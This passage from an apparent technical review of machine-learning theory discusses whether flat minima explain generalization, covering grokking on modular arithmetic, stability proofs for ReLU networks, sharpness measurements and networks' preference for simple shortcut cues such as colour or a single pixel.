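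In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain the preference for the generalizing solution in terms of circuits, meaning groups of weights that carry out a computation together. The generalizing circuit is slower to learn but more efficient, meaning that it gives the right answer a higher score for the same total size of weights. Cross-entropy loss falls as that score rises, and weight decay penalizes large weights, so together they gradually shift the network from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one. Memorizing also becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because each new pair needs its own storage, while the rule takes no more storage for 5,000 pairs than for 1,000. The generalizing circuit is therefore more efficient only above a critical dataset size.

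This is a preference for small weights rather than flat regions. A penalty on squared weights corresponds to a bell-shaped starting distribution, which is denser near zero, so a solution with small weights would have more local volume than one with larger weights even if their basins had the same shape. Like Madhow and Wang's bound, efficiency favours a loophole that works on every training example over memorization, and over the rule too if the loophole needs less weight.

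### A lower learning coefficient

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) describe grokking as a move from a basin with a higher local learning coefficient (LLC) to one with a lower LLC. The lower-LLC basin's volume shrinks more slowly as the loss cutoff goes to zero. They studied addition modulo a prime $p$ in a network trained on squared error, with $K$ hidden units that square their inputs.

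For the memorizing solution they treat the hidden weights as frozen, so that only the output weights count. When $K$ is larger than $2p-1$ but much smaller than $p^2$, this gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p(2p-1) \;\le\; \lambda_{\text{mem}} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}pK$$

For the generalizing solution they count all the weights. Each hidden unit has $2p$ incoming weights and $p$ outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four changes nothing, so only $3p-1$ directions per unit affect the output. Each direction contributes one half to the LLC:

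$$\lambda_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1)$$

Their main experiment used $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$. With these values, the formulas give a memorizing LLC between 2,782.5 and 27,136 and a generalizing LLC of 80,896, the opposite of the order Cullen and colleagues describe. One reason is that the first formula leaves out the hidden weights and the second includes them, so the two numbers don't describe the same model.

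The second formula also overcounts at this size. It assumes that small weight changes can alter the outputs in 161,792 independent ways, but the full addition table has only 148,877 outputs (2,809 pairs with 53 outputs each). Cullen and colleagues call the formula a generic reference value and warn that a trained network may have a lower LLC. For instance, if several hidden units duplicate each other, a smaller effective number of units replaces $K$. That number would have to be below about 343 for the generalizing LLC to fall under the upper limit for memorizing. This is possible, but Cullen and colleagues also found that the final LLC grew in proportion to the width, even though every width generalized, so wider networks don't seem to consist of a fixed small solution plus spare units.

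The evidence that the LLC falls is therefore the measured curve. Across 100 random starts, the estimated LLC rose to a peak, then declined while validation accuracy climbed and training accuracy stayed the same. It kept falling after the network had generalized, then levelled off. The patterns were similar with other primes, widths, learning rates and weight decays. The height of the curve means little, because changing only the estimator's settings moved the result for one trained network by orders of magnitude. The researchers kept those settings fixed and compared the estimates only with each other.

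*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested whether such measurements can predict how long grokking takes. The study trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53 and measured the LLC before and after grokking in the 168 that grokked. It then combined the LLC $\lambda$ with the training loss $L$ to get the free energy, $N L + \lambda \log N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. By analogy with chemical reactions, the time to grok should depend exponentially on the change in free energy. The trend had the expected direction, but the fit was loose. This isn't very surprising, since the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the barrier between two states, not on the difference between them. Lakkapragada leaves measuring the barriers to future work.

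A footnote in the same study reports that, on a task of fitting sine waves, a wide network that had memorized its data had a *lower* LLC than a small model built from the right waves. This doesn't contradict Cullen and colleagues, because the two models had different architectures and so didn't share a loss landscape. But it shows that a low LLC alone can't identify a solution that generalizes.

### A smaller basin

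Fan and colleagues found that basin volume fell during grokking. They trained a network with one hidden layer on about a third of the pairs modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, test accuracy rose greatly, and the volume of the region with a loss below 0.01 shrank steadily. The same happened with 31% and 30% of the pairs, where grokking took longer. Training an MNIST network for longer changed its basin volume only slightly.

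The volume was already shrinking while test accuracy was still flat. This fits an account by Nanda and colleagues, in which a network builds the generalizing circuit gradually and removes the memorized parts at the end. It also means the timing doesn't link the shrinking volume specifically to generalization.

Fan and colleagues take the result as a counterexample to the flat minima hypothesis but not to the volume hypothesis, since training found the larger basin first. That seems too generous to the volume hypothesis, which doesn't explain why training then left the larger basin for a smaller one. Weight decay is a possible reason, because it keeps moving the weights after the training loss has stopped changing.

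The same study's comparison of dataset sizes on modular addition suggests the opposite, that better generalization goes with a larger basin, as the flat minima hypothesis predicts. The network trained on 2,822 pairs, 30% of the total, could sit in a smaller basin than networks trained on more pairs, but the differences were about as large as the variation between random starts.

### What could reconcile the two results

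A solution can have a lower LLC and still have a smaller basin, because the LLC describes the limit as the cutoff goes to zero, and Fan and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.01. For example, if a one-parameter loss is $w^2$ around the memorizing solution and $10^6 w^4$ around the generalizing one, the LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4, but the generalizing solution has the smaller basin at that cutoff.

| Loss cutoff | Width of basin for $w^2$ | Width of basin for $10^6w^4$ |
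|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.011 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |

The basin with the lower LLC is ten times narrower than the other at a cutoff of 0.01 and ten times wider at $10^{-10}$. Fan and colleagues tried a cutoff of 0.001 on modular addition and found the same trends, but they did this for the comparison of dataset sizes, not for the grokking run. As the table shows, reducing the cutoff tenfold may be far too little to reveal a reversal in which basin is wider.

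However, this explanation fits the definition of the LLC better than the way Cullen and colleagues measured it. Their procedure moves the weights randomly around the trained network, and the estimate is 30 times the average rise in loss, so an estimate above 0.3 means that the loss rose by more than 0.01 on average. Unless the two groups scale their losses very differently, the measured LLC describes a region where the loss reaches above Fan and colleagues' cutoff, not one where it stays close to zero.

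Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which is closer to what random perturbations measure. The trace peaked before the jump in accuracy, fell during it, and rose again once the network had generalized, while the LLC kept falling. In a bowl-shaped basin, a higher trace means steps in random directions reach the cutoff sooner. The rising trace before and after the jump would therefore match Fan and colleagues' shrinking volume, but the falling trace during the jump would not. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement, and differences between the experiments probably explain some of it too.

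Both groups used a single hidden layer, so the architectures are unlikely to explain the discrepancy. The training differed more. Fan and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer with its default settings for up to 5,000 passes, while Cullen and colleagues used a very weak weight decay of 0.00001 for 100,000 passes. Neither group measured its own network with the other's method, which would be the most direct test.

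Changing weight norms are another possible explanation. Fan and colleagues scale each perturbation by the size of the weights, so if weight decay shrinks the weights during grokking, they measure sharpness with smaller perturbations. They found that their conclusions held without this scaling, but they checked only on MNIST.

### Whether flatness is necessary

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used a measure much like Fan and colleagues' and got the opposite result. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the pairs in a modular arithmetic task and measured relative flatness, which multiplies the curvature in the last layer by the squared size of its weights. A low value means a flat solution. The measure stayed high while the network was memorizing and dropped sharply at about the time the network began to generalize.

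Fan and colleagues scale random perturbations by the weights, which also amounts to multiplying curvature by squared weight size, though across all the layers. Differences in the measure are therefore less able to explain the conflict between these two results than the conflict with the LLC. The loss is a likelier explanation. Han and colleagues' formula for relative flatness assumes cross-entropy, under which growing confidence alone can lower the curvature. They prove that when all the images or number pairs in a class give the last layer the same input, relative flatness goes to zero exponentially as the output weights grow. If the generalizing circuit gives higher scores for weights of the same size, as Varma and colleagues found, the network could look flatter simply because it has become more confident.

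Han and colleagues tested for a causal role by rewarding sharpness during training, though on ordinary images and text, not on modular arithmetic. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed around 60% under the reward, compared with about 78% at best. When they removed the reward after 200 passes and applied standard regularization, accuracy recovered and the sharpness score fell from 2,210 to 1.9. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was about 38% with the reward and 43% without it.

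These experiments show that forcing a network to be sharp can delay or reduce generalization. They don't show that flatness is strictly necessary, since a very sharp network still got 60% accuracy on a ten-class problem. The reward also conflicts with the loss, because it affects training only while the network's predictions are uncertain, so it may do harm by discouraging confident answers. Han and colleagues also note that encouraging extra flatness does little to improve generalization, and they suggest using relative flatness more as a diagnostic than as a training target.

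### Description length and total volume

If the generalizing network does sit in a smaller basin, the description-length argument for flat minima needs re-examining. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured description length directly in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. They simplified a network's weights as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result like a computer file. The compressed size rose as the network memorized and fell as it generalized, at every loss tolerance they tried. Networks trained without regularization stayed complex and never generalized.

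Fan and colleagues cite this to argue that their final network is sharp but simple. A network can be both because the length of its description depends on how many numbers it contains as well as how precise they are. Ten thousand unrelated weights at 3 bits each take 30,000 bits. If a pattern generates all the weights from 2,000 numbers, those numbers can have 10 bits each and still take only 20,000 bits. The waves in the generalizing solution are such a pattern.

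DeMoss and colleagues also found that small weights don't guarantee a simple network, because a network can store details in the later digits of its weights. They added random noise to the weights during training to prevent this, along with a penalty on complex weight matrices. Weight size, description length and basin volume are therefore different quantities, and an explanation of grokking based on one doesn't carry over to the others.

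Fan and colleagues also raise the possibility that the generalizing basins for modular addition are small but very numerous. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, come closest to testing this. They used a version of the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate the total volume of parameter space at each combination of training loss and test accuracy, for a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 67. At low training loss, the generalizing states filled far more of the space than the memorizing ones. The volume also had no dip between the two, so the network didn't have to pass through a rare intermediate state.

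This supports the volume hypothesis for solutions as a class, whatever the size of each basin. But the result comes from a different network than Fan and colleagues', and the volumes depend on the limits set on each layer's weights. With the overall size of the weights fixed instead, the advantage of the high-volume states was much smaller but didn't vanish. Weight size therefore seems to account for much of the difference in volume. It can't be the whole cause of grokking, because the same study's experimental optimizer, which steers towards high-volume states, found generalizing networks with large weights almost without delay.

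Total volume explains little about the delay in generalization. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, a follow-up from August 2026, points out that the volume account simply attributes the delay to slow movement once the training loss has fallen and the gradients are weak. The paper also accepts that generalizing states occupy much more space than memorizing ones, so the open question is how training reaches them.

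The transformer in Zhang and colleagues' study grokked on $x+y$ and on $x^2+y$, but it couldn't learn $x^3+xy^2+y$ from half of the pairs, even though this rule also fits every training pair exactly. A network can therefore memorize the training pairs instead of learning the intended rule if that rule doesn't suit the network, even when the rule is simple to write down.

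## What can be proved about flat solutions, and how regularized networks compare

Experiments on modular arithmetic have given conflicting results about whether the generalizing network is flatter, partly because each group trained and measured its networks differently. Proofs avoid this problem. For networks with one hidden layer, researchers have proved what every sufficiently flat solution must look like and whether it can memorize the training data. Whether it can memorize depends on how many numbers each input contains and how the inputs are arranged.

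### One input number

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with one hidden layer of rectified units that takes in a single number $x$ and predicts another. Training uses gradient descent on squared error, with all the examples included at each step. The network's graph is a chain of straight segments, with a kink wherever a hidden unit switches on.

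Their argument starts from the stability limit described earlier: with step size $\eta$, gradient descent can't settle in a minimum whose largest curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. They then proved that low curvature limits how much the function can bend:

$$\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx \;\le\; \frac{h_{\max}}{2} - \frac{1}{2} + x_{\max}\sqrt{2L}$$

Here $L$ is half the mean squared error, and $x_{\max}$, assumed to be at least 1, limits the size of the inputs. The integral adds up the changes in slope at the kinks, each weighted by $g$, which is large in the middle of the data and falls towards zero at the ends. Small changes to the weights of a unit that is active on half the training set move the loss a lot because they affect half of the errors, while a unit that switches on just before the last example hardly affects the loss.

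If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a kink at 0 has a weight of about 0.14 and a kink at 0.9 about 0.00017. For a network that fits its data exactly, a step size of 0.4 allows a weighted total of 2, so the slope near the middle can change by a total of about 14. With a step size of 0.01, it can change by about 710.

Fitting noise takes much more bending than that. Suppose the labels are pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, on $n$ evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring labels differ by about $\sigma$ over a distance of about $2/n$, so the slopes are of order $\sigma n$, and they change at nearly every point. The total bending is therefore of order $\sigma n^2$, which quadruples when the training set doubles. Qiao and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the largest curvature of the loss at any exact fit is of order at least $\sigma n^2$, however many hidden units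 the network has. Gradient descent can't settle on such a fit unless the step size shrinks like $1/n^2$.

This is the clearest evidence so far that memorization requires a sharp minimum. The argument doesn't depend on how much volume the minimum occupies, because gradient descent with a large step size can't stay at a sharp minimum even if it starts right next to it.

They also proved that, for flat solutions, the gap between training loss and expected loss shrinks as $n^{-2/5}$ or faster. The squared error against the true function shrinks as $n^{-4/5}$, which is close to the best possible rate for functions with limited bending. The second result assumes bounded weights and a network that fits the training data at least as well as the true function does. They didn't prove that training reaches such a network, but it did in their experiments. Both rates hold only well inside the range of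 the data (the middle two-thirds, for evenly spread inputs), because the limit on bending is weak at the ends.

In one experiment, they fitted 30 noisy points from a tent-shaped function with 100 hidden units. Larger steps gave smoother curves with fewer kinks, while very small steps gave curves that followed the noise. But steps that are too large can rule out the true function if it bends sharply. The theorem limits only bending, so a loophole that is nearly a straight line would easily satisfy it.

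### Many input numbers

The weak spot at the ends of the range becomes much more serious when each input contains many numbers. If five training points lie on a line, a hidden unit can be active on only the first point or only the last, but a unit that is active on the middle point is also active on every point to one side of it. If the five points lie around a circle instead, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other four, so each point can have a hidden unit that is active on it and on no other training point. Five such units can store any five labels, and the network gives the same uninformative output over most of the space between the points.

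Such a network can be very flat. Each private unit affects only one of the $n$ examples, so it adds little to the curvature of the average loss even if its weights are large.

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, worked out the consequences for inputs spread uniformly through a ball of radius one in $d$ dimensions. If a unit switches on at a distance $t$ from the centre, its weight in the bound on bending scales as $(1-t)^{d+2}$. At $t = 0.9$ this factor is $10^{-3}$ in one dimension and $10^{-12}$ in ten. Meanwhile, the share of inputs in the outermost tenth of the radius rises from 10% in one dimension to 65% in ten.

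A proof shows that flat solutions still generalize eventually, but that the data they need grows exponentially with the dimension. Networks with small weights avoid this exponential growth, because private units need large weights. The table shows how much more data is needed at each rate to halve the gap between training loss and expected loss, ignoring constants.

| Type of solution | Rate | Data needed to halve the gap, $d=10$ | $d=50$ |
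|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, proved guarantee | $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$ | 4.2 million times | $5\times10^{30}$ times |
| Flat, best possible in the worst case | $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ | 45 times | 47 million times |
| Small weights | $n^{-1/4}$ | 16 times | 16 times |

Gradient descent does find these solutions. Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions. With a step size of 0.9, the largest curvature stayed near the stability limit of 2.2, most units were active on at most 10% of the data, and the squared error against the true function was 1.105. The noise had a variance of 1, so the network had fitted nearly all of it. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, the error was 0.055. Two settings changed at once, but the smaller step size allows more curvature, so the stability limit can't explain the improvement.

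### The shape of the data

Real images are not spread evenly through a ball. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, asked which arrangements of data make private units possible. The worst case is a sphere, where every point lies on the surface. They proved that a network with at most $n$ hidden units can fit any labels on $n$ distinct points of a sphere with a largest curvature of at most

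$$1 + \frac{D^2+2}{n}$$

where $D$ is the size of the largest label. For 1,000 examples with labels no larger than 1, that is 1.003, well below the limit of 5 for a step size of 0.4. On a line, the curvature needed to memorize noise grows as $n^2$. On a sphere it doesn't grow at all.

If the data lie on a few flat pieces of dimension $m$ inside a much larger space, the guarantee depends on $m$ rather than the full dimension, with a rate of $n^{-1/(2m+4)}$. An experiment in 50 dimensions compared data on a sphere with data on a set of 20 lines, using the same training recipe and labels with a noise variance of 1. On the sphere, the squared error against the true function was 1.02, so the network had memorized the noise. On the lines, the error was 0.07, and many of the network's units fired on 10–40% of the examples.

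Handwritten digits behave more like the lines. With 30,000 inputs and the same labelling function, a network quickly fitted the noisy labels of random Gaussian inputs but resisted fitting those of MNIST images for tens of thousands of steps. Its errors on MNIST were larger for outlying images, which are the easiest to separate from the rest. This may explain some of the conflicting results on memorization and sharpness, since the relationship can differ between typical and unusual examples in the same training set. But these theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, and a deep network transforms its data at every layer.

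*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) adds that a network may learn a coherent group of examples through a shared feature, even if private units could isolate the group. Examples that share a loophole would form a coherent group, so the network could learn the loophole the way it learns any useful pattern. The geometry of private units would then not reveal the loophole.

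### When the rule and the lookup table are equally flat

The results so far concern solutions below some limit on curvature, which leaves open whether the flattest solution generalizes well. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) tested this on a task where each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and considered only networks that fit the training set exactly.

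For such a network the trace is $\frac{2}{n}\sum_i \|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2$, so it depends on how sensitive each training output is to the weights. With one hidden layer and biases, they showed that

$$\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2 \ge 2\,\|x_i'\|\,|y_i|$$

where $x_i'$ is the input with an extra 1 for the bias. The right side depends only on the example. With $d = 30$ the trace therefore can't fall below $4\sqrt{31}$, or about 22.3, whatever rule the network follows.

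Two different networks reach this minimum. One has four active units, which compute the product correctly for every input. The other has a unit for each training example that responds only to that example, which is possible because every input is a corner of a hypercube. This second network outputs zero on all other inputs, so if it is trained on 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs, it is wrong on all the rest. The two networks have exactly the same sharpness. They may still differ in volume, since the four-unit solution leaves most of a wide network's weights free to vary, but the trace doesn't measure that.

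Small changes to the architecture alter the result:

| Network with one hidden layer | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Does SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes, for a suitably complete training set | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

Batch normalization rescales each hidden unit's activity across examples, and layer normalization rescales each example's activity across units. The right-hand column comes from experiments with 100 training examples and $d = 30$. In the network with biases, SAM reached a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay did but generalized much worse, and its test accuracy began to fall after 4,000 passes through the data. In the last row, flat memorizing solutions exist but SAM avoided them. Wen and colleagues conclude that something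 besides low sharpness must guide SAM, which agrees with what Baek and colleagues found for noisy labels.

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, give a more hopeful result for Gaussian inputs, with labels that depend on only a few directions and as many examples as dimensions. They report a proof that, with little noise and a network suited to the task, every solution close to the minimum trace generalizes. For rectified units, solutions whose hidden units point in the wrong directions are sharper by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ or more. They attribute the difference from the hypercube result to the hypercube's discrete inputs, and argue that a set of Gaussian inputs rarely consists only of corners of the shape it spans.

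That explanation seems wrong at this sample size. In $d$ dimensions, $d$ points in general position are always corners of the shape they span, just as three points in ordinary space form a triangle. For each point, a rectified unit can be active on only that point, even without a bias, and such private units reach the minimum trace. The theorem is therefore doubtful for rectified units unless there is more data. With well over $2d$ Gaussian inputs and no biases, private units almost never exist, so a result of this kind is more plausible.

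### Sharpness in ordinary trained networks

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) compared sharpness with test error across large collections of ordinary networks. It used adaptive sharpness, which scales each perturbation by the size of the weight it changes, so the rescaling trick does not affect it. The comparison used a rank correlation, where 1 would mean that sharper networks always have higher test error.

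Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative. In 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures, the flatter networks did worse on unusual images such as sketches. Fifty copies of the language model BERT, differing only in their random seeds, had learned about equally well to judge whether one sentence follows from another. But their errors ranged from 45% to 95% on HANS, a harder test made of sentence pairs on which simple word-matching cues fail. No correlation with sharpness exceeded 0.04, so sharpness couldn't be used to identify which copies relied on those cues.

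Many of the ImageNet networks had not reached a minimum, which could have hidden a real effect. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. For the residual networks, the overall correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure. It was strongly positive among networks trained with the same data augmentation and mixup settings, but those settings changed sharpness and accuracy in ways that didn't match. For the transformers, one version of the measure gave −0.68. Sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate, and a high learning rate helps in some set-ups but harms in others. In fine-tuning, for example, it can damage useful features from pretraining.

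They also give a simple reason why no single measure will work everywhere. In a small linear model with suitably scaled perturbations, average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. A solution with coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) therefore has lower average sharpness than one with (1, 1, 1, 1), at 2 rather than 4, but higher worst-case sharpness, at 2 rather than 1. Average sharpness favours solutions that use few inputs, while worst-case sharpness favours solutions that use many, so which measure predicts generalization depends on how many inputs the true rule uses.

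### Better networks in sharper minima

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, not its quality. They trained residual networks, VGG networks and vision transformers on the CIFAR collections and TinyImageNet, and compared plain training against weight decay, data augmentation and SAM using matched random seeds. They measured sharpness in three ways, two of which are unaffected by rescaling layers.

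The regularized networks were often sharper than the plain ones, yet more accurate, better calibrated and more robust. In a plot of 240 minima for an 18-layer residual network and a 19-layer VGG on CIFAR-10, flatter minima tended to have smaller generalization gaps among the networks trained without regularization, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. As in the 2023 results, a trend within one group of networks didn't hold across the whole collection.

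Confidence may partly explain why the regularized networks are sharper. Cross-entropy becomes flatter as a network's predictions become more confident, and correcting for the rescaling of layers doesn't remove this effect. Augmentation and weight decay lower confidence, which improves calibration but also raises measured sharpness. The regularized networks could therefore be sharper without having learned more complex functions.

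The result for SAM is especially surprising because SAM is designed to find flat minima. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, found that SAM does find flatter minima when sharpness is measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Switching from SGD to SAM for only the last one to five of 200 passes gave a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 nearly the same test error as using SAM throughout. The largest eigenvalue also dropped steeply after a late switch across their experiments. This supports a role for flatness on clean labels, where the gain can come at the end of training, unlike with noisy labels. Mason-Williams and colleagues measure sharpness differently, so SAM may well flatten the steepest direction while raising their sharpness scores.

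They tested the proposal more directly on artificial two-class problems by moving the classes closer together, so that the network needed a tighter boundary between them. Networks could still classify new points perfectly, but the minima became sharper, and learning the boundary took more training. Confidence could also contribute to the increase in sharpness, but memorization can't explain it, because these networks made no mistakes on new data. This fits the margin account of the poisoned networks, in which a wide-margin loophole could be flatter than the intended rule.

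## Colour, shape and other shortcut cues

Poisoned networks have to store a lot of exceptions, but many real loopholes are simple rules. If cows mostly stand on grass in the training photographs, a network can label them correctly by responding to a large green area, a feature researchers call a shortcut cue. The argument that memorized exceptions sit in narrow minima also suggests that a simple shortcut should sit in a wide one, possibly wider than the intended rule's.

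### Four cues that fit equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which several cues predict the label perfectly. Most of their images come from DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background, to which they added colour. Suppose every image with label 1 shows a small red square, every image with label 2 a medium green ellipse, and every image with label 3 a large blue triangle. A network can get all the labels right from size, colour or shape alone. When shown a small green triangle, it will answer 1 if it uses size, 2 if it uses colour and 3 if it uses shape.

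The experiment had four cues (colour, shape, scale and orientation) with three classes each. The researchers tested each network on images with every combination of cues and scored its answers against each cue in turn. A network that uses only colour scores 100% against colour and 33.3% against each of the others.

A fully connected network, a 20-layer residual network and a vision transformer were each trained from ten random starts. All three scored close to 100% on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer made almost no use of the other cues, while the residual network also used scale to some extent, shape less and orientation least. When colour was not among the cues, the networks relied most on scale.

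The networks showed a weaker preference in the same test on photographs of faces. Ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, and all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. No single cue accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on faces like those in training, so they probably also used an unlabelled cue.

In this design, a network that classifies by colour and one that classifies by orientation both fit every training image, so both are solutions on the same loss landscape. Training accuracy therefore cannot explain why the networks learn to use colour.

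### The landscape around each cue

Ordinary training on the ambiguous images almost never produces a network that classifies by orientation. To get one, Scimeca and colleagues trained the residual network on images with every combination of cues, labelled by orientation. They trained networks for the other cues in the same way, so that each network saw the same amount of data. They then measured the loss around each network on the ambiguous images.

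They first plotted the loss on a plane through each solution, spanned by two random directions. The surface was wide and flat around the colour solution and formed a narrow valley around the orientation solution. In the face data, the ethnicity solution was only slightly flatter than the age solution.

They also measured the average rise in loss over 100 random directions. The loss again rose fastest around the orientation solution, but with faces it rose fastest around the gender solution, even though the networks preferred gender to age.

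Low confidence may also explain why orientation looks sharp. In a separate test, networks with as many as 273,000 parameters couldn't fully learn the orientation labels. If the orientation network in the plots was also unsure of its answers, that alone would have raised its curvature.

In another test, researchers moved each network's weights varying distances from its solution, retrained it for 50 passes through the data, and checked which cue it used. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large moves, while those that had relied on other cues gradually switched to colour as the moves grew. By this measure, colour had the widest basin, followed by shape, scale and orientation. For faces, the order was ethnicity, gender and age, though those networks didn't settle on a clear cue within the 50 passes.

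This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a large enough move is much like a new random start, and training from a random start leads the network to rely on colour anyway. The width of colour's basin is therefore partly another measure of the preference it is supposed to explain. The order of the other three cues is more informative, but it puts shape ahead of scale, whereas the residual network preferred scale.

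The researchers also found curved paths between pairs of solutions along which the loss on the ambiguous images stays near zero. Along each path, the network usually switched cues once, and quickly. On the path from colour to orientation, the network kept using colour until it was close to the orientation end. On the path from ethnicity to gender, it used ethnicity for more than half of the path.

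These paths mean that the colour and orientation solutions share one connected region of low loss, so the important difference is how much of that region each cue fills. The position of the switch on a single curve suggests that colour fills more, but not how much more, and the study didn't estimate the volumes.

### Why simple cues should take up more space

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference to the complexity of the cues. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ of a function $f$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No procedure can calculate it in general, so they used network size as a proxy, varying the width of the residual network to find the smallest version that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error.

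| Cue | Parameters needed | Preference of the residual network | Width of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1st | 1st |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3rd | 2nd |
| Orientation | over 273,000 | 4th | 4th |

Ranking the cues by estimated complexity gives exactly the same order as ranking them by preference. The estimates depend on the type of network. This type gets colour directly from pixel values but has to combine many pixels to compute an angle.

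To connect complexity with volume, they cite a bound by Valle-Perez and colleagues on the probability $P(f)$ that random parameters produce the function $f$:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ don't depend on $f$. The shape network needed 16,400 more parameters than the colour network. If each parameter counted as one bit and $a$ were 1, the upper bound on $P(f)$ would be about 4,900 orders of magnitude lower for shape than for colour. The true value of $a$ is unknown, so this only shows how steeply the bound falls. An upper bound also makes complicated functions rare without guaranteeing that any particular simple function is common.

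If the designer wanted the network to classify shapes and colour was an accident of the data, the unwanted solution, classifying by colour, is simpler and flatter and probably has more volume. If the designer wanted colour, the same geometry would favour the intended solution. The preference for wide regions therefore protects against loopholes only when they are more complicated than the intended rule, and it favours them when they are simpler. This fits the proposal by Mason-Williams and colleagues that sharpness reflects a function's complexity, not its quality.

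### Speed as another explanation

A network may also rely on a simple cue because it learns that cue sooner. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a network with one hidden layer. Each input has $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The intended rule multiplies the first two numbers and flips the sign. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

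The shortcut grows exponentially from the start of training. Once it classifies most examples confidently, those examples produce almost no gradient, and the network stalls in learning the product rule. If $\lambda$ is small enough, the network ends up right on nearly every example where the shortcut works and wrong on nearly every example where it fails. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the product rule if the shortcut were absent.

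As with wrong labels, each example that the network gets wrong counts for more in the gradient, so exceptions can outweigh the ordinary examples if there are enough of them. With a margin of 3 where the shortcut works and −3 where it fails, exceptions that make up 10% of the examples outweigh the rest by about 2 to 1. If they make up only 0.1%, the ordinary examples outweigh them by about 50 to 1. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that with a constant share of exceptions the network eventually learns the product rule, although it keeps the shortcut in a separate group of units.

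*Complexity Matters (2024)* reports that, in experiments, simple shortcuts slowed the learning of the intended feature, and networks still represented the shortcuts after learning that feature well. Even a shortcut only slightly simpler than the intended feature could slow learning substantially.

Neither result depends on flatness. If the shortcut has no exceptions and training uses squared error, the two rules in this problem have equally flat solutions, as measured by the trace of the Hessian. Wen and colleagues' lower limit on the trace, from the previous section, depends only on the inputs and the size of the labels. The product rule reaches it with four hidden units, and the shortcut can reach it with two, one active when the third number is +1 and the other when it is −1. The shortcut probably has more volume, since it leaves more of the network's weights free to vary, but the proof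 about training speed doesn't depend on that.

Speed and volume are hard to tell apart because simplicity seems to increase both, and the colour experiments can't separate them. The experiments show that the preferred solution is often flatter and easier to return to, but they don't show that this is why training reaches it.

### A single pixel and a white patch

Two studies from 2022 added artificial shortcuts to ordinary images and found flatter loss landscapes. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, wanted to stop people from training networks on images without permission. For each CIFAR-10 class, they searched 8,192 combinations of position and colour for a pixel that would differ strongly and consistently from the original images, and set it to that colour in every training image of the class.

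An 18-layer residual network trained on these images classified 15.6% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.0% after ordinary training. When the researchers put each pixel on images from other classes, the network predicted the class paired with that pixel 72.4% of the time. Wider networks and small vision transformers also failed on clean images.

A network trained on clean images still classified 99.5% of the modified training images correctly, so the changed pixels barely affected the intended solution. But when the researchers continued training such a network on the modified images, it too ended up using the shortcut. Flatness may not explain this switch, because the clean network still had some loss left to reduce and relying on the pixel was a quick way to reduce it.

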